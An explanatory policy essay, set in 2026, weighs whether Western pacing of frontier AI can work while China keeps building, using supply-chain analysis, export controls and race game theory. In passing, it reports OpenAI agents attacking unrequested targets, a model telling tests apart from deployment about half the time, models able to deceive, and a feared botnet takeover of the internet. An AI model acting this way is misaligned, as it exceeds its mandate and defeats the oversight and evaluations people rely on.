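# Can Western Coordination Slow Frontier AI While China Keeps Building?

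## What slowing frontier AI would require, and of whom

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest ones, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek follow them. Some leaders of the American companies now want to slow the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The usual word for this is pacing.

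The matter became urgent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

The usual objection to slowing frontier AI is that China would keep building anyway. The strength of that objection depends on what a slowdown would restrict and who would have to agree to it.

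### What goes into a frontier model

Developers build a model from data, algorithms and compute. Data is the text, images and other material the model learns from. Algorithms, or methods, determine the model's design and how it learns. Compute is the computing power used to run that process, and it depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they run. In training, the chips pass the data through the model piece by piece and adjust its parameters (billions of internal numbers, also called weights) until its predictions improve. Using the finished model also requires chips.

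*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rates these inputs by how easily a government could control them. It adds skilled people as an input and the trained model as the output.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Can its holder keep others from using it? | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
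| Can anyone measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Do few suppliers control it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Only compute rates high on every count, for physical reasons. By their estimate, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its building needs permits and a large power connection. An inspector can count the chips and look up their speed in the specifications. Only one developer can use a chip at a time. A published method, by contrast, is very easy to copy. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

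Withholding chips could slow frontier AI because developers at the frontier have so far been unable to manage without them. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, by which a model's basic performance improves as its developer adds compute, data and parameters.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that counting has limits. A satellite picture can show a data centre, but not whether its machines are training an AI model or doing ordinary office computing, and a determined government could put some of the machines underground. Finding out what a chip is doing requires the cooperation of whoever runs it.

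### From chip design to data centre

The United States dominates chip design, the first step in making AI chips. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip, according to figures from Sastry and colleagues. The other large American designers are AMD, Google and Amazon. All four companies use other firms to manufacture their most advanced chips.

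Printing circuits as fine as theirs takes a lithography machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes one. The think tank MacroPolo says each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. A chipmaker might get by with older equipment, but much less efficiently.

The machines go to fabrication plants. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced fabrication, according to the research institute Epoch AI. A fast processor also needs memory that can supply data quickly enough, called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. South Korea leads in HBM through SK Hynix and Samsung, and the only other large supplier is the American company Micron. TSMC also mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step known as advanced packaging.

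The finished chips go into data centres, another stage that the United States dominates. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres that can train large models, and most AI developers rent from companies like these. Renting also lets a developer remotely use chips in another country's data centre, without any chip crossing a border.

Shortages move along this chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a packaging shortage in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by a memory shortage that Epoch expects to last through 2027. The four American designers took nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025, but only about 11 per cent of advanced processor wafers over 2024 and 2025, because phones, PCs and networking equipment use those wafers too. AI companies can therefore get more wafers by outbidding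 phone makers, but they can't get more memory until manufacturers build new production lines.

So no country has the whole supply chain. The United States has both ends and relies on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea for most of the steps between.

### Export controls, and three ways past a shortage of chips

Governments act on the supply chain abroad mainly through export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to another country. The American rules of October 2022 barred selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the equipment and software for making such chips.

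A developer short of chips can compensate by improving its methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, compares compute to a car's fuel and better methods to a more efficient engine. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer with half a rival's chips but methods twice as efficient has the same effective compute.

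A second way is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, gaining part of what that model's owner paid to develop. Distillation is adversarial when the owner forbids it.

Open weights help people who want to use a model more than people who want to build one. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Users still need chips to run the model, but they don't have to train it from scratch, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

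### Who would have to agree

People who call for "coordination" on AI may have any of four arrangements in mind, and each needs different signatures.

The companies could agree among themselves to slow down. Even if all of them would like to, none wants to go first, because its rivals can release something better while it holds back and win over its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reflects this worry. 80,000 Hours reports that it allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. A joint commitment would ease the fear, but competition law restricts agreements among rivals to hold back a product. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

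A national law would bind every developer in the country, willing or not, but few outside it. Proposals for American law already differ widely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines one based on risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

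Slowing frontier AI would also require allied governments to cooperate, for two reasons. Limits on the supply of chips work far better if the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments apply them too. And a company whose training is capped at home could otherwise train its next model in a friendly country without a cap. Amodei's phrase "democratic coordination" covers deals among companies, legislation and diplomacy among allies, but a chief executive can deliver only the first.

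Coordination with China is different because each government would want proof that the other was keeping its word. According to The Indian Express, Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and leave a shared speed limit on self-improving AI for later. Both governments could comply with the narrow agreements without slowing AI development.

### What would go slower

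"Slowing" is just as vague a word. The version easiest to police from outside is a cap on the computing power that a company may use to train a single model, which governments would raise gradually. Regulators can count chips and ask data-centre owners for records. However, a developer can keep improving its models under a fixed cap by making its algorithms more efficient.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on compute. He would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds unless their safety has improved to match. This approach depends on safety tests, which are not yet good enough. 80,000 Hours reports that testers found Astra, an OpenAI model, could tell around half the time that it was in a test, which makes good behaviour in tests hard to interpret.

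Another approach leaves the chips running but limits the use of AI in AI research. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait may grow. Amodei suggests that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. Satellite images cannot show which model a researcher is using, so this kind of rule needs inspectors inside the company. Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's to do this work.

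Delaying releases requires less of a company and slows the frontier less, because the developer can still use the model internally, including to build the next one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A delay also doesn't remove the danger from models used inside a company, which Sastry and colleagues think may in some cases be the greater danger. It does keep a new model away from outsiders who want to distil it, including Chinese developers.

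Halting training is the strongest measure, and a halt can last anywhere from a few weeks to forever. OpenAI stopped its largest training run for some weeks in 2026 to tighten security. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but a company can postpone one run without asking the whole field to stop. Even a general halt to training would leave today's models in use.

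### If China stays out

If American and allied developers slow down together under laws that bind them all, and China signs no agreement, what they can gain depends first on their lead. That lead is the time between an American model reaching some level of capability and the first Chinese model matching it.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the coalition leads by ten months (a number picked only for the example) and both sides have been moving at the same pace. If the coalition halves its pace and China keeps to the old one, China draws level after twenty months. The best model in the world is then ten months behind where it would otherwise have been, and China sets the pace from then on. In general, with a lead of *L* months and a coalition moving at a fraction *s* of the old pace, China catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. The more sharply the coalition slows, the sooner China catches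 up, but the delay to the frontier at that point always equals the original lead. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei as wanting to keep that lead "as large as possible" so that democracies have room to pace development.

The calculation assumes that China's pace does not depend on America's. If Chinese developers move quickly partly because they distil and copy American models, they will slow when the Americans do, and the coalition will gain more time than its current lead. If they find better methods or get more chips than they have now, it will gain less. It remains an open question whether a slowdown by a coalition that excludes China would slow frontier AI worldwide or only let China take the lead.

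## The view that restraint by democracies only hands China the lead

President Donald Trump and other senior figures in Washington believe a slowdown without China would only let China take the lead. Two weeks after Amodei published his essay, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

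Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. China will keep developing frontier AI whatever the democracies do.
2. It can do so without American chips, models or other inputs.
3. Limits on AI bind only the developers who obey them.
4. Coming second to China would be worse than the risks of moving fast.

If all four premises are true, democracies that hold back give up their lead, and the danger remains under another government's control. Most people who make the argument state only one or two of the premises.

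### Who holds which premise

House Speaker Mike Johnson's argument assumes that China won't stop. On CNN on 13 September 2026, he opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", as TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* reports. Two days later he repeated that the country would lose its edge under a moratorium, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), and he rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI. But he didn't object to companies slowing down voluntarily, saying "If they want to slow it down, they should." This is hard to reconcile with his argument, because the country would lose the same edge whether a significant slowdown was voluntary or compulsory. Perhaps he expects the companies to slow down only briefly, or wants them to be able to speed up again without waiting for Congress.

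The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, argues that an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to abide by it, and that some of them don't want to pause. This is a strong objection to a worldwide halt on all AI development, but a weaker one to limits on frontier training alone, because only a few companies can afford such training.

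"There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the AI race on 8 September, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, and indicated that even the large American defence budget would not protect the country.

Trump agrees that the winner takes everything, and he thinks the risks of moving fast are small. He said on 13 September that whoever wins AI wins, and the next day he called the alarm about AI "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He had softened a little by 19 November, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation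 of AI* (2026). He still opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

None of these three politicians has argued at any length that China can manage without American inputs. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* comes close, arguing that China lacks scale but has more than enough skilled engineers to build very powerful systems, so Washington can delay China but not hold it off indefinitely. The article disputes Amodei's hope that the United States alone might have the most advanced AI. Its argument is about the long run, so it may not rule out a slowdown that needs only a few years.

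Amodei himself concedes part of this argument. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). The article appeared in China's Global Times, and the Chinese experts it cites regard both American positions as attempts to contain their country.

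### Do export controls work?

People who oppose a slowdown disagree about whether chip controls hold China back. Bessent thinks they do. He told a House committee on 15 September that AI runs on advanced chips, that the United States has a substantial lead in them, and that keeping other countries from getting them was "very important". Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* also quotes his complaint that Chinese developers distil American models, a term he called "a polite scientific word for steal". In November he told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Johnson said the same month that consensus on limiting those exports was growing, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026).

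These statements are hard to reconcile with the premise that China can carry on without American inputs. If Chinese developers need American chips and learn from American models, Washington has some influence over their speed, and an American slowdown might slow them too. Bessent can still oppose a slowdown, but he has to argue that China is close enough to overtake a slower America even with those handicaps, and that being overtaken would be too harmful to risk.

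Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said in an interview reported in Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma* that restricting access to American technology could strengthen Chinese competitors. He called the policy a mistake that would be hard to unwind. The usual reasoning is that Chinese firms that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Chinese chipmakers, which can then use the revenue to improve their products.

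Nvidia has a direct commercial interest in this argument. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion of its revenue, about 8 per cent, in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). In 2025, Huang's lobbying helped reverse a ban on chip sales to China. Nvidia would also lose sales if American companies trained fewer or smaller models, and Huang dismissed the risks of AI as overblown. These interests don't refute his claim about Chinese competitors, but it needs support from people who don't sell chips.

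Huang resigned on 12 November after press reports about his private life. Five days later, Nvidia set up an export control committee, to which its existing trade compliance team will report (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*). The committee deals with compliance, so its creation is weak evidence that Nvidia has changed its position on the policy.

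### Making the race safer without slowing it

*The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, University of Technology Sydney, 2026) presents a milder version of the view. It accepts that neither country will slow down and looks for other ways to reduce the danger. Washington fears that slowing would let China catch up, while Beijing fears falling further behind. But both would suffer if an AI-enabled cyber incident spread through third countries, shared software and supply chains, so they can cooperate on containing such incidents without trusting each other, sharing models or changing pace.

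Zhang and Du point to a similar obstacle to openness. A developer that reports a failure helps everyone else avoid it, but bears the burden alone and may show attackers where its systems are weak.

Bessent moved towards this position in the autumn. In a speech on 10 November he said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the countries. When Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met later that month, they agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes.

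At home, Bessent prefers liability to a slowdown. He told the House committee that the best guarantee of safety was to hold AI companies responsible for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, says companies frightened by their own unreleased models can hold them back without anyone's permission. He suspects that the companies that want common rules are trying to shut out newer rivals and are afraid of lawsuits.

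Liability also imposes costs, mostly on companies within reach of American courts. Its supporters evidently think American developers can carry some burdens that their Chinese rivals escape and still keep the lead, so their disagreement with Amodei is partly one of degree. The milder version also doesn't address his main worry, because a warning channel helps once something has gone wrong but does not give safety researchers more time before the next model arrives.

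### The argument as a game

The argument is easier to test using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In this example, the United States and China each choose once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. The numbers are invented.

| | China restrains | China races |
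|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back. Promising to hold back doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking its promise.

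The 5 is the value of winning an unsafe race. Suppose instead that this value is only 2, because the winner may well lose control of what it has built.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the United States does better to restrain if China restrains (a payoff of 3 against 2) and to race if China races (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither side gains by switching alone. This is an assurance game, in which each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. If China restrains with probability *q*, the United States gets an average payoff of 3*q* from restraint and 1 + *q* from racing, so restraint is the better choice when *q* is above one half.

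Bessent's claim and Trump's affect different numbers in these tables. If losing to China would be a catastrophe, the payoff of 0 should be much lower. If it were −8 in the assurance game, the United States would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would restrain itself before doing the same. But mutual restraint stays stable however low that payoff is. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again only if an unsafe victory is worth more than mutual restraint, which is easiest to believe if the risks are as small as Trump says. Someone who fears both a Chinese victory and a loss of control faces an assurance game, and has good reason to want a reliable way to check whether China is restraining itself.

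*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The paper argues that supporters of racing may overestimate its benefits, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. The tables leave out this second effect because in them each side chooses without seeing what the other does. If American racing encourages Chinese racing, restraint has the extra benefit of raising *q*.

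### How dangerous must racing be?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a numerical answer for a game between two companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of a game of this kind from earlier work by Domingos and Han. In each round, a company moves forward by 1 if it develops its AI safely and by 1.5 if it develops it unsafely. From the fifth round onward, the race has a 0.2 probability of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. A company that develops unsafely risks losing everything at the end, including the prize.

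The calculation compares a company that always chooses safe development with one that never does, where *p* is the chance that the unsafe company loses everything.

| Average payoff to a company that is | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − *p*) | 68 × (1 − *p*) |

At *p* = 0.3, unsafe development yields a payoff of about 85 against a safe rival and 48 against an unsafe one. It beats safe development in both cases, but the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma because they get 48 each if both are unsafe and would get 59 each if both were safe. At *p* = 0.7, the unsafe payoffs fall to about 36 and 20, and the companies are in an assurance game, where each does best by matching its rival's choice. The game changes from one type to the other at *p* = 0.515. Above 0.921, safe development is the better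 choice even against an unsafe rival. Below about 0.13, there is no dilemma because both companies do better in an unsafe race than in a safe one.

In this game, mutual safety can hold only if an unsafe company faces a more than 50% chance of ruin, which supports those who expect a race. However, only the company that took the risk can be ruined. If a frontier model caused a catastrophe, careful developers might suffer as much as careless ones, so a developer would gain less by being careful alone.

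### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI, which the paper assumes will be powerful and transformative. Safety is a matter of degree in the model, and each team can improve its chances of finishing first by skimping on precautions.

A simple model of the trade-off has two teams. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of precaution *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). A team's speed is its skill minus *s*, and the faster team wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*; otherwise a disaster leaves both teams with nothing. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and its rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

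Suppose both teams know that the leader's skill exceeds the follower's by *d*. To overtake, the follower must cut its precautions to just below *s* − *d*, where *s* is the leader's level of precautions, and its expected payoff is then also just below *s* − *d*. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Staying behind is at least as good when *s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader therefore takes precautions of *d*/*e*, or full precautions if *d* ≥ *e*.

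With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses *s* = 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. Other values give these chances:

| | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead of 0.1** | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| **Lead of 0.3** | 0% | 40% | 70% |

A larger lead makes the race safer, while more hostility (*e*) makes it more dangerous. The follower's hostility is what matters here, because the leader cuts corners to avoid being overtaken. If Beijing views an American victory as Bessent views a Chinese one, *e* is close to 1, and the United States can only be as careful as its lead allows.

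According to *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams can also increase the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill in developing the AI. One reason is that extra teams tend to narrow the skill gap between the top two. If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best team's average lead over the runner-up is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

More surprisingly, the paper finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. The two-team example, with *e* = 1 and the same random skills, shows the same effect. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, a team that cuts its precautions by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by about *x*, which is worth *xs*. The cut also makes victory less valuable by *x*, an expected loss of *x*/2 at even odds of winning. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = 0.5, so the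 chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both skills, a team that is slightly behind knows how much precaution it must give up to get ahead. The leader's precautions then equal its lead, which averages a third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent.

### Races in which each side can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team decides once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh wrote with companies in mind but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

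In the model, safety advances at a steady rate, but more slowly than the firms can. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's, but both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose that racing side by side would raise each of two firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, that safety advances at half of top speed, and that the firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year. If they start level with each other and with safety, both could keep pace with safety for ever. Their profits would then grow at 5 per cent a year with no risk of disaster, and each firm would be worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10, times its current annual profit. If both raced for ever under a constant yearly disaster risk *h*, each would be worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + *h*)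 times its current annual profit. That is about 14 times if the risk is 2 per cent a year, and less than 7 times if it is 10 per cent. Racing is therefore more profitable than keeping pace with safety only if the yearly risk is below 5 per cent.

The firms may race even if pacing themselves would bring a higher joint profit. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the assurance game, and when the risk is high, pacing is the only one. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms also favour pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

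Their pacing strategy is relevant to the premise that China won't stop, because in it the firm that is behind always races. The leader goes a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, neither wants to push much further, because a disaster would hit both. A leader's pause can therefore be part of a stable pattern even while the follower keeps racing, provided that the follower also fears the danger. If Chinese leaders thought the danger as small as Trump does, they would not have this reason to stop.

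Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. When firms can hide new capabilities until release, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowledge is dangerous. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach by speeding up, while the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once and can use what they know only to decide how many to skip. The case for inspecting Chinese data centres therefore depends on the two governments being able to respond to what inspectors find.

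*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three causes of racing: impatience, a disaster risk whose harm falls partly on others, and the contest for first place. Only the contest requires a rival, so an American company might still move faster than is good for everyone else if China had no frontier developers. It would value early profits and would not bear all the losses from a disaster. Liability of the kind Bessent proposes would make it bear more of them. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took society's losses into account.

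### The same pressure between companies

American AI companies face this problem among themselves, even though they share a single government. Axios ran the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and experts told Fortune (2026) that no single company could credibly slow down alone.

Pausing first may also set a company back further as AI improves. 80,000 Hours estimates that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. If a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running around the clock, the same pause might put that competitor several months ahead.

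Changes in company rules fit this picture, including the exception in OpenAI's 2025 framework for cases where rivals are less careful. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company expects of itself as its models become more capable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's unconditional pledge to pause if those safeguards were not ready. The pledge had bound Anthropic but none of its competitors, which is the position that people who make the futility argument warn democracies against.

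Anthropic itself has argued, according to Fudan University's summary of a report, that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. The company proposed a conditional pause instead, in which frontier laboratories in several countries would stop together and each verify that the others had stopped. On that reasoning, both the United States and China would have to take part.

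Even so, the companies' behaviour doesn't match a strict prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed a training run by some weeks without waiting for every rival to do the same, though a short delay is easier than an open-ended halt for a company with a strong model already on sale.

### What the models assume

In all of these models, the chance of disaster and the value of winning are assumed or left as unknowns, not measured, and the conclusions depend on the numbers chosen. In the two-company game, raising the chance of ruin from 30 to 70 per cent turns a race that neither company can escape into one that both can. No experiment has established where the risk from frontier AI falls in that range.

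The models also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker with fixed aims. But American policy comes out of arguments among Trump, Congress, chip designers and AI companies, who disagree about the risks and what counts as winning. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the first AI will be transformative. If being first brought only a temporary commercial advantage, losing would matter less, and both sides could be more careful.

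The most important assumption for the dispute over China is that a follower's top speed does not depend on the leader. The two-company game and Fudenberg and Koh's model both make this assumption, as does the simple arithmetic of catching up. These models therefore cannot show that China would keep its pace while America slowed down, because they assume it.

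## The view that democracies can slow down within their lead

Amodei agrees that America could lose its lead to China if it slows down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that American companies can slow down as long as they stay ahead, and that Washington can let them slow down further by holding China back.

Amodei did not always think extra time was worth having. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he writes, models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and safety research on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and act coherently on their own. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend). He also thinks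 time is short. In September he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

### Three steps and a limit

The first step is to place outside evaluators inside every frontier company, with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators station in banks, and he considers them the main way to verify any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

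The promise has been hard to keep in full. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies give evaluators access, but less than employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. Even so, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, saw enough of Anthropic's work to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that Anthropic then removed some of the data from the published version. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the result.

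In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives an example of such a limit. If a model could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that the model met specified alignment standards before developing it further.

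The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, where possible and where each side can check the other. Amodei does not insist on taking the steps strictly in order.

Until the third step succeeds, Chinese developers remain free to go at full speed. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, begins a critique of the plan by quoting the limit that follows from this. If democracies slow by more than their lead, Amodei writes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.)

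This is why Amodei, in an essay about slowing down, also calls for measures against China. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wants Washington to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation. He expects these measures to widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years".

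That last phrase comes from an article in China's Global Times, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted. In Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang calls the plan contradictory because Amodei proposes to hold China back and then needs its cooperation in the third step. Anthropic, however, expects Beijing to be more willing to deal with a United States that is far ahead.

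### How much time a lead buys

If American developers work at a fraction *p* of normal speed and Chinese developers work at a fraction *q*, an American lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(*q* − *p*) months.

If America has a seven-month lead and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed, the lead lasts 7/(1 − 0.5), or 14 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a recent estimate of six to seven months for the lead. By the time the lead runs out, the slowdown has delayed the frontier by seven months, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

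The result changes quickly if China slows as well:

| China's speed (*q*) | Months until China draws level | Delay to the frontier by then, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| 0.8 | 23.3 | 11.7 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 17.5 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 35 |

To delay the frontier by a year, America would need China to slow to about 79 per cent of its normal speed. For a two-year delay, China would need to slow to about 65 per cent. ChinaTalk argues that some of this slowdown might happen without new controls, because Chinese developers would have less to copy if America slowed down.

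A longer lead would also allow a delay of one to two years. If China continued at its normal speed, the lead would have to be as long as the delay. Four months before Amodei's essay, his company Anthropic published *2028* (2026), which argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act against smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres and distillation.

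The paper describes two imagined futures. In the first, Washington has closed these loopholes, and a capability that American companies release in 2028 reaches China only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has left them open, and Chinese models are a few months behind American ones. Beijing puts them to use faster at home, and Chinese companies sell cheap AI and data centres to much of the world. The paper also warns that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models without enough precautions, and that governments become reluctant to regulate them.

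Anthropic uses the two futures to illustrate its argument for tighter controls and attaches no probabilities to them. In the paper, it discusses using the lead to set rules and norms for AI, but does not propose that American companies slow down. In September, Amodei added slowing down as a use of the lead.

However, the danger he describes could arrive within a year, while the longer lead would take several years to build. Until then, democracies could slow down only within their present lead. Washington is also hesitant to extend that lead. According to NDTV, Trump has been open to selling China some fairly advanced Nvidia chips, and tougher measures could prompt Beijing to restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

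### Who supports the plan, and who would profit

Support for some kind of slowdown had been growing among the companies' staff before Amodei wrote. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) notes that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki went further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards.

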